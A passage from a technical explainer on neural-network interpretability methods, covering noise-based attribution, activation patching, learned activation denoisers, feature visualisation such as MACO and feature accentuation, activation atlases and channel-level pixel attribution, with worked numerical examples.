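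They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The bottleneck's maps changed clearly after the first replacement, so they depend on what the network has learned and not only on the photograph.

### Carrying the bottleneck back to the pixels

The bottleneck's estimate assumes that activations follow independent bell curves. This is reasonable in deep layers but increasingly wrong towards the input, where the method overestimates information and so replaces too much with noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, show the effect on a photograph of a broom. As they moved the bottleneck to earlier layers of VGG16, the map spread out evenly and the broom faded from it, so denoising hid even the main evidence.

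Their alternative, InputIBA, starts with a bottleneck in a deep layer, where the assumption holds better. It then searches for a noisy pixel mask that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer. It finds this mask by training a generative model against a second network that learns to distinguish the two sets of activations. Finally, it uses the mask as the reference for a new bottleneck on the pixels and searches again. Processing one photograph takes 24 seconds.

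On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell inside the object's box, averaged over many thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476, the original bottleneck 0.356 and extremal perturbations 0.421. Guided Backpropagation also scored 0.421, even though earlier work had shown that it largely reconstructs the image instead of explaining the prediction. Sharp maps that happen to follow the object can therefore score well on this measure.

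Zhang and colleagues also ran the more demanding delete-and-retrain test that Khakzar and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, deleting up to 70% of the pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients didn't lower accuracy. The bottleneck's rankings did much better, so its advantage isn't only visual.

Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better still. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these two methods did better because their maps are smoother, so they smoothed the InputIBA maps and got similar results. So smoothing a map can improve its score on a test of importance without adding information about the network.

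### Blocking weak units in the backward pass

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, remove noise from the gradient and leave the activations unchanged. A saliency map is the plain gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through every unit whose activation was positive and stops at the others. Kim and colleagues argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, so background texture leaves many units positive, and the gradient spreads through all of them. Multiplication then amplifies the noise at each further step towards the pixels.

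There were already other explanations for the specks. They might be pixels that really affect the network's decision, or they might come from kinks in the score function, which make the gradient change sharply between nearly identical images. Saturation could also leave important pixels with small gradients.

To support their account, Kim and colleagues gradually removed activations over the object or over the background in 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing object activations did more damage, but the network seemed to retain both kinds about equally often. They judged retention by looking at pictures of the activations and left a proper count to later work, so this central part of their explanation is less well supported than the finding that object activations matter more.

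Their method, Rectified Gradient, adds a condition. A unit passes the gradient *R* down only if

*a* · *R* > *τ*,

where *a* is its activation. This is gradient times activation again, now used as a filter at every layer. In most of the comparisons, *τ* was the 98th percentile of the layer's values, so only the top 2% of units passed anything on.

An example from the paper shows what this keeps and what it discards. Suppose a score equals

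*a*₁ + 10*a*₂ − 100*a*₃ + 1000*a*₄,

and the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The plain gradient is largest for *a*₄, which contributes nothing here. The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a strict threshold keeps only *a*₂. That is sensible if the question is what supported the class. But the method has removed *a*₃, which changed the score more than all the others together. Kim and colleagues do this deliberately, because they want to explain why a class got the highest score.

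The filter can also erase weak features that support the class. A high threshold can drop a hundred units that contribute 1 each and keep a single unit that contributes 20, even though the hundred contribute more in total. The threshold also changes the apparent reason for a decision. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles marked the butterfly along with flowers or grass, while thresholds above the 95th percentile marked mainly the spots on its wings.

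Kim and colleagues tested their maps by retraining networks on altered CIFAR-10 images. One test replaced the pixels ranked most important, and the other replaced the least important. For each test, they combined the results for several proportions of replaced pixels into one score, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Most important pixels replaced | Least important pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|
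| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Saliency map | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Rectified Gradient is much better than gradient times input at selecting pixels that are enough to train on, but barely better at finding pixels whose removal hurts performance. This fits with the method keeping only the strongest evidence, since a network that loses that evidence may learn to use weaker evidence elsewhere.

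In another experiment, Kim and colleagues pasted the same random patch into a corner of every training image. Saliency maps highlighted the patch although it couldn't help distinguish the classes, whereas Rectified Gradient and DeepLIFT gave it little attribution. The saliency maps may be right about the network's sensitivity and still be a poor guide to the evidence for the class. A network trained only on images with this patch may well respond if the patch changes, and the gradient measures that response.

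### Averaging over noise

*SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to a photograph several times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

*M*(*x*) averaged = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *M*(*x* + *ε*ᵢ).

It also works with integrated gradients and other gradient methods. The random specks tend to cancel, while marks that appear in most copies remain.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the activations can reveal relevant channels that a single gradient misses. In the ear and fur example, every gradient was zero because the two activations add up to 4 and the score is capped at 2. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation, the sum of ear and fur falls below the cap in about 8% of copies, and in those copies the gradient is 1 for both. The average gradient is therefore about 0.08 for ear, 0.08 for fur and 0 for grass, which distinguishes the irrelevant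 grass channel from the other two.

However, the averaged map describes a neighbourhood of images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it much clearer than the plain gradient but slightly less precise about the original photograph. If raising an activation increases the score in the original but lowers it in many of the noisy copies, the two effects can cancel, so that a feature the network used disappears from the map.

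The method also introduces some noise of its own into the result. Adding noise to an image can push a pixel outside the range of possible values, for example to brighter than white, so the gradient is computed for a kind of image the network never receives in normal use. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that this accounts for up to 12.6% of the result.

In the retraining tests by Kim and colleagues, SmoothGrad scored 0.554 and 0.444, almost the same as a random ranking. The tests used small networks and one image dataset, but they show that a cleaner map does not necessarily identify the pixels that matter more accurately.

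Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add noise to the network's weights instead of to the photograph. They multiply each weight by a random number with a mean of 1, compute a map for the altered network, and average the maps from several such networks. They recommend enough noise to remove about 5% of the network's accuracy above guessing, so a network with 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes would drop to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the photograph, using half as much of each.

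They compared these methods on 256 images of handwritten digits, each pasted onto an unrelated photograph so that the background couldn't help identify the digit.

| Map | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small input changes (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
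| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Faithfulness, which measures how well the attributions predict the effect of changing pixels, improves only slightly, while stability improves fivefold from the plain gradient to FusionGrad. A map averaged over random changes is almost bound to be stable when the photograph changes a little, so its stability is little evidence that the explanation is true. The better localisation is more useful evidence, because the digit's position was known and the background was uninformative.

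Bykov and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well why SmoothGrad helps, but they suspect that noise moves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where the gradient is strong. NoiseGrad's map is an average over many copies of the network with slightly altered weights. If a feature depends on a delicate balance between weights in the original network, most of the copies may lose it.

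*SmoothGrad* also found that training with noisy images produces cleaner maps. But this gives a different network, which may recognise labradors differently, so its clean map can't explain the original network.

### Restoring clean activations

In activation patching, researchers run a network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copy selected activations from one run into the other. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. Denoising here means replacing activations, not using an algorithm to remove noise from them.

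*Where To Look?* (2026) applies denoising to a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record its score and activations.
2. Add random noise to the image and record the lower score.
3. Run the noisy image again, but replace one activation vector with the one from the original image.

The result is the share of the lost score that comes back:

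recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

If the clean score is 0.30, the corrupted score 0.20 and the patched score 0.27, the recovery is 0.7. The recovery is above 1 if the patch raises the score above the clean one, and negative if the patch lowers it below the corrupted one.

Denoising tests whether the restored activations are sufficient to recover the output while everything else is still corrupted. Noising tests whether those activations are necessary, by corrupting only them and checking whether the output survives. The difference shows in an example with two channels, ear and fur, which are both 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

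| How the network combines the channels | Restore only ear in the corrupted run | Corrupt only ear in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(ear + fur, 2) | Score rises from 0 to 2 | Score stays at 2 |
| Both are needed: min(ear, fur) | Score stays at 0 | Score falls from 2 to 0 |

Noising alone would miss the ear in the first network, as would denoising alone in the second. Weak features are especially easy to miss with denoising, because restoring one may have no effect unless others are restored too. Restoring channels in groups and using both noising and denoising reduces this risk.

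Denoising can also miss earlier parts of the network that contribute to the output. In a language-model example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), denoising finds a single neuron, while noising also finds an attention head and the word representations that feed into that neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because it already combines their information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch doesn't rule out other mechanisms, and the same is true of preserving masks.

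The most important choice for separating features that share the same pixels is the corrupted image. Random noise damages ear shape and fur together. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) instead replaces the whole image with a related one, such as a goat in place of a puppy, and restores activations from the puppy image. A more specific pair could show the same labrador with floppy ears and with pointed ears. If restoring one channel brought back the original classification, that would be good evidence that the channel carries information about ear shape, because the fur is the same in both images.

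Clean activations have an advantage over zeros because they come from a real photograph. But a patched layer mixes values from two images, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted values around it. It recommends patching in unrelated activations as a control and combining the results with ablation.

Patching a mixture of channels can also change the output through a dormant pathway, the problem described earlier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this happens when the mixture combines a direction that differs between the two inputs with an unrelated direction that affects the output.

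A damaged photograph may have no clean version. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for the activations that reverse a wrong answer caused by image damage, and also tests replacement activations taken from a digitally restored photograph. A restoration program could invent plausible fur that wasn't in the scene, so the experiment would be testing the program's guess.

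These vision experiments use models that process images and text together, and restore the activations of image tokens, the patches into which a model divides a picture. The equivalent in GoogLeNet would be to copy the 196 activations of one inception4d channel from the clean run into the corrupted run. This needs no further training, but the results from token-based models don't show how well it would work in GoogLeNet.

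### Learning what normal activations look like

A learned denoiser could in principle repair an edited layer without a matching clean image. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built one for language models in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They wanted to improve steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A larger vector has a stronger effect but can push the activations so far from normal that the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

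They trained a diffusion model on one billion sets of activations from a middle layer of a Llama language model. Training mixes a real activation *a* with noise *ε*:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tε*.

This is the same mixture as in the information bottleneck, with 1 − *t* in place of *λ*. The bottleneck uses noise to remove information, while the diffusion model learns to fill in what the noise removed. It predicts *ε* − *a*, the direction from the activation to the noise, and moves the mixture the opposite way in small steps.

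Suppose *a* is 3, *ε* is −1 and *t* is 0.5, so *z* is 1. The correct direction is −1 − 3 = −4, and moving back from *z* by half of that gives 1 + 2 = 3, the original activation. But the diffusion model receives only the 1, and an activation of 2 with noise of 0 would have produced the same mixture. The model therefore has to rely on which activations were common in training and on the other activations in the same vector.

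Luo and colleagues repair a steered activation by mixing it half and half with noise and then denoising it in 20 steps. More noise allows a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit. At the same level of fluency, the repaired activations produced a stronger steering effect than unrepaired ones in tests of sentiment, personality traits and other concepts. Larger diffusion models with more training did better. A language model graded both fluency and the steering effect.

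These are good results for steering, but they don't show that the repair makes an explanation more accurate. More fluent text means that the later layers received input closer to what they normally receive, not that the repaired activation isolates the feature under study.

Luo and colleagues also passed unedited activations through the same process, which raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05. This increase is small, about a quarter of the increase caused by the dictionary reconstruction they compared it with. But an ideal denoiser would leave normal activations unchanged, so this one removed or altered something that the language model used. Luo and colleagues list information loss among their method's limitations. Weak or unusual features are probably most at risk, because the denoiser replaces missing details with common ones.

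Diffusion models have also been trained on the activations of vision networks. Luo and colleagues cite two that model the activations of DINO, but both are used to generate images. Using a learned denoiser to repair the channel masks of a convolutional classifier is an untested proposal.

For GoogLeNet, a researcher could train a diffusion model on inception4d's activations for many ordinary photographs. After applying a channel mask, the researcher would add noise to the whole block, denoise it and run the later layers to compute the score. The diffusion model would have to process all 196 positions together, whereas Luo and colleagues' model processes each token separately.

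The denoiser could undo the mask. If the mask removes fur but keeps the labrador's ears, eyes and muzzle, the most natural completion is a dog with fur. The score would recover, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need fur. Holding the fur channel at zero during denoising would stop the denoiser from restoring that channel, but it could still restore the same information through other channels.

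Such a method would need several checks before anyone used its masks as explanations. The class scores of unmasked photographs should stay nearly the same after denoising, including for classes that depend on faint textures. Researchers should also measure how much of each removed feature denoising restores. They could also train a classifier on images with a known weak clue, such as a faint watermark, and check whether the repaired masks still identify the channels that carry it.

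## Which generated or selected images show what a channel detects?

To find out what an important channel detects, a researcher can generate images that activate it strongly or select photographs that do. Photographs are easy to recognise, but each contains many properties, so it can be unclear which one activates the channel. Generated images can separate that property from things that merely appear alongside it, but they are often hard to interpret.

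### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation generates an image by adjusting its pixels until a chosen activation is as high as possible:

*x*\* = the image *x* with the highest *a*ₖ(*x*).

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard step of the search,

*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*a*ₖ/∂*x*,

where *η* is the step size. The program starts from random noise and repeats this step many times, while the network's weights stay fixed. Like a mask search, it usually ends at a local maximum, an image that is better only than similar ones.

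The activation can come from one position or from the whole channel. For a channel of inception4d, using the whole channel means adding up all 196 activations, which rewards the pattern at every position and tends to fill the picture with copies of it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses whole channels for most of its pictures of GoogLeNet.

Even with a carefully tuned step size, the plain search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the channel strongly. These patterns seem closely related to the adversarial patterns that appeared in unsmoothed pixel masks.

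Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why these patterns form, but they think layers that skip positions are an important cause. Suppose a filter covers three adjacent pixels in a row and moves two pixels at a time, so that it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each belong to two windows, but pixel 4 belongs to only one. If all the weights are 1 and every window counts equally, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. Every step of the search then adds stripes one pixel wide, whatever the channel detects.

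### Random shifts and a different description of the image

One remedy is to shift the image by a small random amount before each step. In the example, a one-pixel shift swaps the 2s and the 1s, so over many steps every pixel gets an average gradient of 1.5 and the stripes disappear. A floppy ear remains because the channel also responds to an ear one pixel further along.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps per picture. At each step they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. An older remedy for noise penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also weakens real edges. *SALVE* (2025) combines such a penalty with random transformations.

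Another remedy, used by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is to have the search adjust the waves that add up to an image instead of its pixels. These waves range from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. The Fourier transform calculates each wave's strength (its magnitude) and where its peaks lie (its phase). In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, so the researchers rescaled the waves to give all frequencies equal energy.

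The rescaling expresses the strength of a wave as *w* × *z*, where *w* is its usual strength in photographs and the search adjusts *z*. By the chain rule, the gradient for *z* is *w* times the gradient for the wave's strength. Since a change in *z* also changes the wave's strength by *w* times as much, a plain gradient step moves it *w*² times as far as it would without rescaling. If *w* is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, equal gradients move the broad wave 100 times as far. Fine detail can still build up, but only if its gradient keeps pointing in the same direction over many steps.

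The rescaling doesn't change which images activate the channel most. It may only speed up the search for them, or it may also lead the search to different local maxima. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found some evidence for each. They also corrected for the correlation between red, green and blue values in photographs. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) still uses Fourier-based activation maximisation, on learned combinations of channels in a network for microscope images.

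A stronger remedy is to restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. These look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the channel and which from the generative model. If the generative model can only produce dogs with fur, its picture for a floppy-ear channel will have fur whether or not the channel responds to fur.

A clear generated image can also show only part of what a channel detects. For one channel of inception4a, an earlier layer of GoogLeNet, the image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so they concluded that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel were broadly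 consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

### MACO

The Fourier method works less well on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on modern networks no matter how many random transformations a researcher adds. They used it to generate pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, and on average the fine waves in these pictures were much stronger than in photographs.

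Their alternative, MACO, gives every wave a fixed magnitude, its average over a set of natural photographs, and searches only over the phases:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* · *e*^(*iφ*)).

Here *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, *φ* holds the phases, and *F*⁻¹ sums the waves into an image. Phase alone can produce shapes because the peaks of many waves form a sharp edge or spot when they coincide and a diffuse texture when they don't. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations: added noise and crops that cover a quarter of the image on average.

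"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" compares MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 pictures that each maximised the score of one ImageNet class. Two of the three measures compare the pictures with real photographs of the class. The third is the accuracy of other image classifiers on the pictures, and the table gives the average over six classifiers.

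| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of a picture from photographs of its class (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, the difference between the sets of pictures and photographs (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
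| Accuracy of other classifiers (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The first two measures favour MACO because they score resemblance to photographs, and MACO builds in part of that resemblance. The third is better evidence, since natural magnitudes alone don't make an image recognisable as a particular class. But it favours features that classifiers share. If one network has learned to recognise chocolate sauce by its spoon, an accurate picture of what it detects for that class might show mostly a spoon, and other classifiers might not recognise it as chocolate sauce.

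Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that showing a misleading association may require an image with unnatural magnitudes. When they removed the transparency mask, the crops and the noise from MACO on FlexiViT, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures became less natural.

These measures apply only to class outputs. Fel and colleagues show MACO pictures for channels inside FlexiViT but didn't score them, presumably because no set of photographs defines the right answer for an inner channel. The benchmark is a reason to try MACO on the channels of a recent network, but it doesn't measure how accurate its pictures of channels are.

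### Feature accentuation

A picture generated from noise can be hard to relate to a particular photograph. A floppy-ear channel may produce a swirl of brown flaps that looks nothing like the labrador whose classification needs explaining. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead starts the search from the photograph itself and strengthens whatever activates the channel. It maximises

*a*ₖ(*τ*(*x*)) − *λ* · ‖*h*(*τ*(*x*)) − *h*(*τ*(*x*₀))‖.

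Here *x*₀ is the original photograph, *x* is the altered one, and *τ* is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. The function *h* gives the activations of another layer in the network, and *λ* sets how strongly the search penalises differences from the original in that layer. Each step averages over 16 random transformations.

The search worked best when *h* was an early layer. It then exaggerated existing details and left most of the background alone. When the researchers measured the difference in pixels instead, the search spread faint patterns over the whole image without changing anything recognisable. With a deep layer, it added details all over the image that had nothing to do with the original.

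Altering a photograph to raise a class score is especially useful for understanding a network's mistakes. One network had classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and altering the photograph to raise the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. The same method can raise an inner channel's activation in several photographs, which shows the different forms its feature takes.

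However, the search can also add a feature that was absent. When the researchers accentuated the class "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of the iguana turned into a school bus, although the photograph counted against that class more than against almost any other. If a photograph already activates the channel as strongly as any similar image could, accentuation changes nothing, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the feature is missing.

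*Feature Accentuation* therefore fades the altered image according to an attribution map, so that changes are visible only where the original photograph supported the feature. It scales the map by values from many photographs. Suppose the highest attribution for "school bus" is 50 in a photograph of a bus and 0.5 in the photograph of the iguana. Scaling both maps by 50 gives the iguana's map a peak of 0.01, so the false bus nearly disappears. Scaling each map by its own maximum would give both a peak of 1 and leave the false bus visible.

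The researchers also checked whether the network processes accentuated images like natural ones. In every layer, they correlated the activations for generated images with those for photographs of the same class. Conventional visualisations had low correlations, while accentuated images correlated more strongly with the photographs than the photographs did with one another. This counts against the worry that accentuation works through unnatural patterns, although a high correlation is likely anyway because accentuation starts from a photograph and penalises changes to it.

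A high correlation with the class doesn't guarantee that an accentuated image faithfully explains one photograph. The paper notes that the accentuated image can activate the network in ways typical of other photographs of the class. A larger *λ* keeps the activations closer to those of the original photograph but allows less exaggeration.

### Selecting photographs

The simplest method uses existing photographs instead of generated images. The researcher runs the network on thousands of photographs, finds the positions where the channel activates most strongly, and crops a patch around each one. It is best to limit the number of patches from any one photograph, because otherwise near-copies of a single detail, such as an ear, can fill the display.

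Choosing the patch size takes judgement. Receptive fields in inception4d are so large that a small patch may leave out what caused the activation. A larger patch includes more of the possible causes, but also more irrelevant objects.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that photographs show variety without extra work, and that a researcher can also look at weaker activations. A generated image normally shows only an extremely strong activation. If the patches with the strongest activations show dogs' ears and those with moderate activations show brown leather bags, the channel may respond to any brown, drooping shape.

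Photographs can't separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. If nearly all the floppy ears in a collection are brown and furry, patches of them can't show whether the channel responds to shape, colour or fur. Pixel masks have the same problem. Generated images can help, because adding fur to the image doesn't improve the search's result unless the fur activates the channel.

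### Clouds of colour on CoinRun

Sometimes only selected images are readable. Activation maximisation produced featureless clouds of colour for a network trained to play the game CoinRun. The pictures were comparable to those from GoogLeNet only in the first layer, which responds to very simple patterns.

They tried many remedies:

- They made the random shifts larger and smaller, and penalised extreme colours.
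- They tried other objectives, such as matching the activations of a reference image and maximising combinations of channels.
- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, and with noise added to the images.
- They briefly tried training it on adversarial images.

The colour penalty shrank the areas of extreme colour, but none of these changes made the pictures noticeably more useful.

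Selecting images worked much better. The researchers took a few thousand frames from the game, reduced the layer's activations to 16 recurring patterns and displayed the image patches that activated each pattern most. In these patches they could recognise coins, buzzsaws, moving enemies, steps and the edges of boxes. A few patterns remained ambiguous, such as one labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

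They suspect that the game doesn't require much visual ability. A network can find coins by checking for a small arrangement of pixels that only coins have in this game. This shortcut works on game frames but behaves unpredictably on the other images that a search can produce. The background shape that the network misidentified as a coin fits this explanation.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Retraining on more varied artwork should have made shortcuts less useful, but it didn't improve the generated pictures. The researchers suggest that the altered game could still be solved with simple visual shortcuts. If they are right, "coin detector" describes what the channel does in the game but not what it would do on other images. An unreadable generated picture may then indicate that the label doesn't apply outside the game, even when the patches look clear.

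CoinRun frames also have a fixed layout. The player is always in the centre, and two small squares in the top left corner show the player's speed. A channel can therefore respond to unrelated things in different places. To detect this, the researchers found the frame with the strongest activation for each position and arranged the patches in the same layout as the screen.

For the coin feature, the left half of the visualization was mostly blank, because coins never appear there. But the top left corner contained white squares, which mean the player is moving right at full speed. A single ranking over all positions could easily have shown only coins. Choosing images separately for each position is less necessary for ordinary photographs, where a dog can appear anywhere, but it may help with images such as X-rays, where the same body part is usually in the same place.

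### Inverting the masked layer

All of these methods can examine one channel at a time, but an explanation of a single photograph may involve 25. Fong and colleagues used feature inversion to picture all the selected channels together. They looked for the image *I* that maximises

(*m* ⊗ *a*) · *a*(*I*),

where *m* ⊗ *a* is the photograph's masked block of activations, as before, and *a*(*I*) is the block for the new image. The dot multiplies the two blocks number by number and adds up the products.

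They ran this search twice for each photograph, once with the full block and once with the masked one, and put the two pictures side by side. The mask sets unselected channels to zero, so details that are clear in the first picture but missing from the second should come from channels not needed for the score. Because the sum runs over positions as well as channels, details tend to appear near their original places in the photograph.

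In the earlier example with ear, fur and grass channels, the objective without a mask is

2 · ear(*I*) + 2 · fur(*I*) + 3 · grass(*I*),

so grass has the most influence although it didn't affect the class score. With a mask that keeps only the ear channel, the objective is 2 · ear(*I*), and the search has no reason to draw grass.

The objective doesn't penalize grass or fur. An image whose fur activation is 2 scores as well as one with no fur, so fur in the second picture doesn't prove that the mask kept the fur channel. The original form of feature inversion would count the extra fur as an error, because it looks for an image whose activations match the given ones.

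*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reduces this problem by multiplying the dot product by the cosine similarity, optionally raised to a higher power. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional and falls as their proportions diverge. With the ear mask, an image with activations of 2, 0 and 0 has a dot product of 4 and a cosine similarity of 1, so it scores 4. An image with activations of 2, 2 and 0 has the same dot product but a cosine similarity of 0.71, so it scores 2.83.

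Fong and colleagues show their pairs of pictures as examples and don't measure how well the pairs identify the selected channels. A useful control would be to invert the same photograph with 25 randomly chosen channels. If the resulting picture showed the same dog, the dog in the masked picture wouldn't be evidence about the selected channels in particular.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) makes a joint picture more simply, using MACO to maximise the sum of the activations that contributed to a prediction. This weights every selected unit equally, whereas inversion gives more weight to units that were strongly active in the photograph. With either method, a reader can't tell which channel produced which detail, and a few easily activated channels may dominate the picture.

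### Semantic dictionaries and activation atlases

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* keeps the channels separate by pairing each activation with an image generated to show what its channel detects. It sorts these pairs from largest activation to smallest and calls the result a semantic dictionary. At the grid cell over the labrador's ear, a reader sees a row of images instead of 528 numbers.

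The pictures replace names because a name can leave out detail, and some visual patterns, such as sunlight on rippling water, have no good name.

Sorting channels by activation shows what the network detected, but not what affected the decision, so an explanation should sort them by contribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this in a separate display, using the same pictures for the channels that contributed most to the class. Both displays are accurate only if a channel detects roughly the same thing in every photograph and its picture shows that thing correctly.

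An activation atlas gives an overview of the combinations of channels that occur together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds one in four steps:

1. Run GoogLeNet on one million photographs and keep the activations of all the channels at one random position in each.
2. Arrange these million lists on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
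4. Generate a picture for each average by feature inversion.

In one middle layer, the atlas had areas for animal heads, for fur and for feet on different kinds of ground. The atlas can also show which combinations support a class. In inception4d, combinations for windows, cranes and water supported the class "fireboat". The window combination supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water and the buildings around the object helped to distinguish the two classes.

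The atlas shows only combinations that occur in the chosen photographs, and an average may blend several distinct combinations. Distances on the atlas are approximate because no flat map can preserve all the distances between lists of about 500 numbers. The atlas is better for learning what a layer can represent than for explaining one photograph.

### Working through a list of 25 channels

If a channel mask has selected 25 channels of inception4d for the labrador photograph, it makes sense to start with the method that takes the least compute and use the others to test its result.

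1. **Select photographs.** One run over a large collection provides patches for all 25 channels, and tests with people have found such patches more helpful than older generated pictures. Include moderate activations as well as the strongest. The main risk is naming something that only accompanies the real feature, such as grass around dogs.
2. **Generate several pictures of each channel.** Use the Fourier method for GoogLeNet, and try MACO for a vision transformer or a deep residual network. If the patches show brown ears on grass and the pictures show ears without grass, the grass was probably incidental. A picture may still show only one of the channel's features, and an unreadable one doesn't prove that the channel has no meaning.
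3. **Accentuate the labrador photograph.** This connects the general name to the dog in question. Fade the result with an attribution map, because the search can draw a floppy ear where there was none.
4. **Invert the layer with and without the mask.** The pair of pictures may reveal a property that depends on several channels together. It can't show which channel is responsible, and a detail may appear simply because the objective didn't discourage it.
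5. **Test each name on new images.** A floppy-ear channel should respond to a black spaniel's ears as well as a labrador's, and much less to the same dog after someone has edited its ears to be pointed. If it responds equally to a drooping leather bag, "floppy ear" is too narrow.

The last step matters most, because a name based on any of these pictures is a guess about how the channel responds to images the reader hasn't seen. If no name predicts the channel's responses, the explanation should refer to it only by its number.

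## How can pixel attribution explain a single channel?

Even a well-chosen photograph doesn't show which part of it activated the channel. Pixel attribution can show this if it is used to explain the channel's activation instead of the class score. The calculation then leaves out all later layers, and the result doesn't depend on any class.

### Changing the target

A channel of inception4d has 196 activations for each photograph, so a researcher has to choose which of them to explain. The target *t* can be the activation at one position *p* or the sum over all positions:

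*t*(*x*) = *a*ₖ(*x*, *p*) or *t*(*x*) = Σₚ *a*ₖ(*x*, *p*).

Attributing the channel's activation at a single position to pixels shows what the channel responded to there. Attributing the sum of its activations over all positions covers every place where it responded, so if it responded to a labrador's ear and to a leather bag, the map marks both.

The methods used for class scores need only small changes. For a gradient map, Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at every other unit in its layer, then run the usual backward pass down to the pixels. With integrated gradients, the pixels' shares add up to the difference between the channel's activation for the image and its activation for the baseline. If the activation is 3 for a photograph and 0.5 for a black baseline image, they add up to 2.5.

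Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the activation falls. Mask optimisation searches for the smallest region that keeps the activation high, using *t* in place of the class score. The hidden pixels must still be filled with something.

### Where a channel fires and what makes it fire

Enlarging the channel's 14 by 14 activation map and laying it over the photograph is quicker than pixel attribution, but it only shows where the channel fired, and the pixels that made it fire may be elsewhere. Suppose a filter covers three neighbouring pixels in a row and adds the two outer ones, ignoring the middle one. The map would highlight the middle pixel, even though that pixel had no effect on the result.

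| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation at that position | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Share in the activation at position 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

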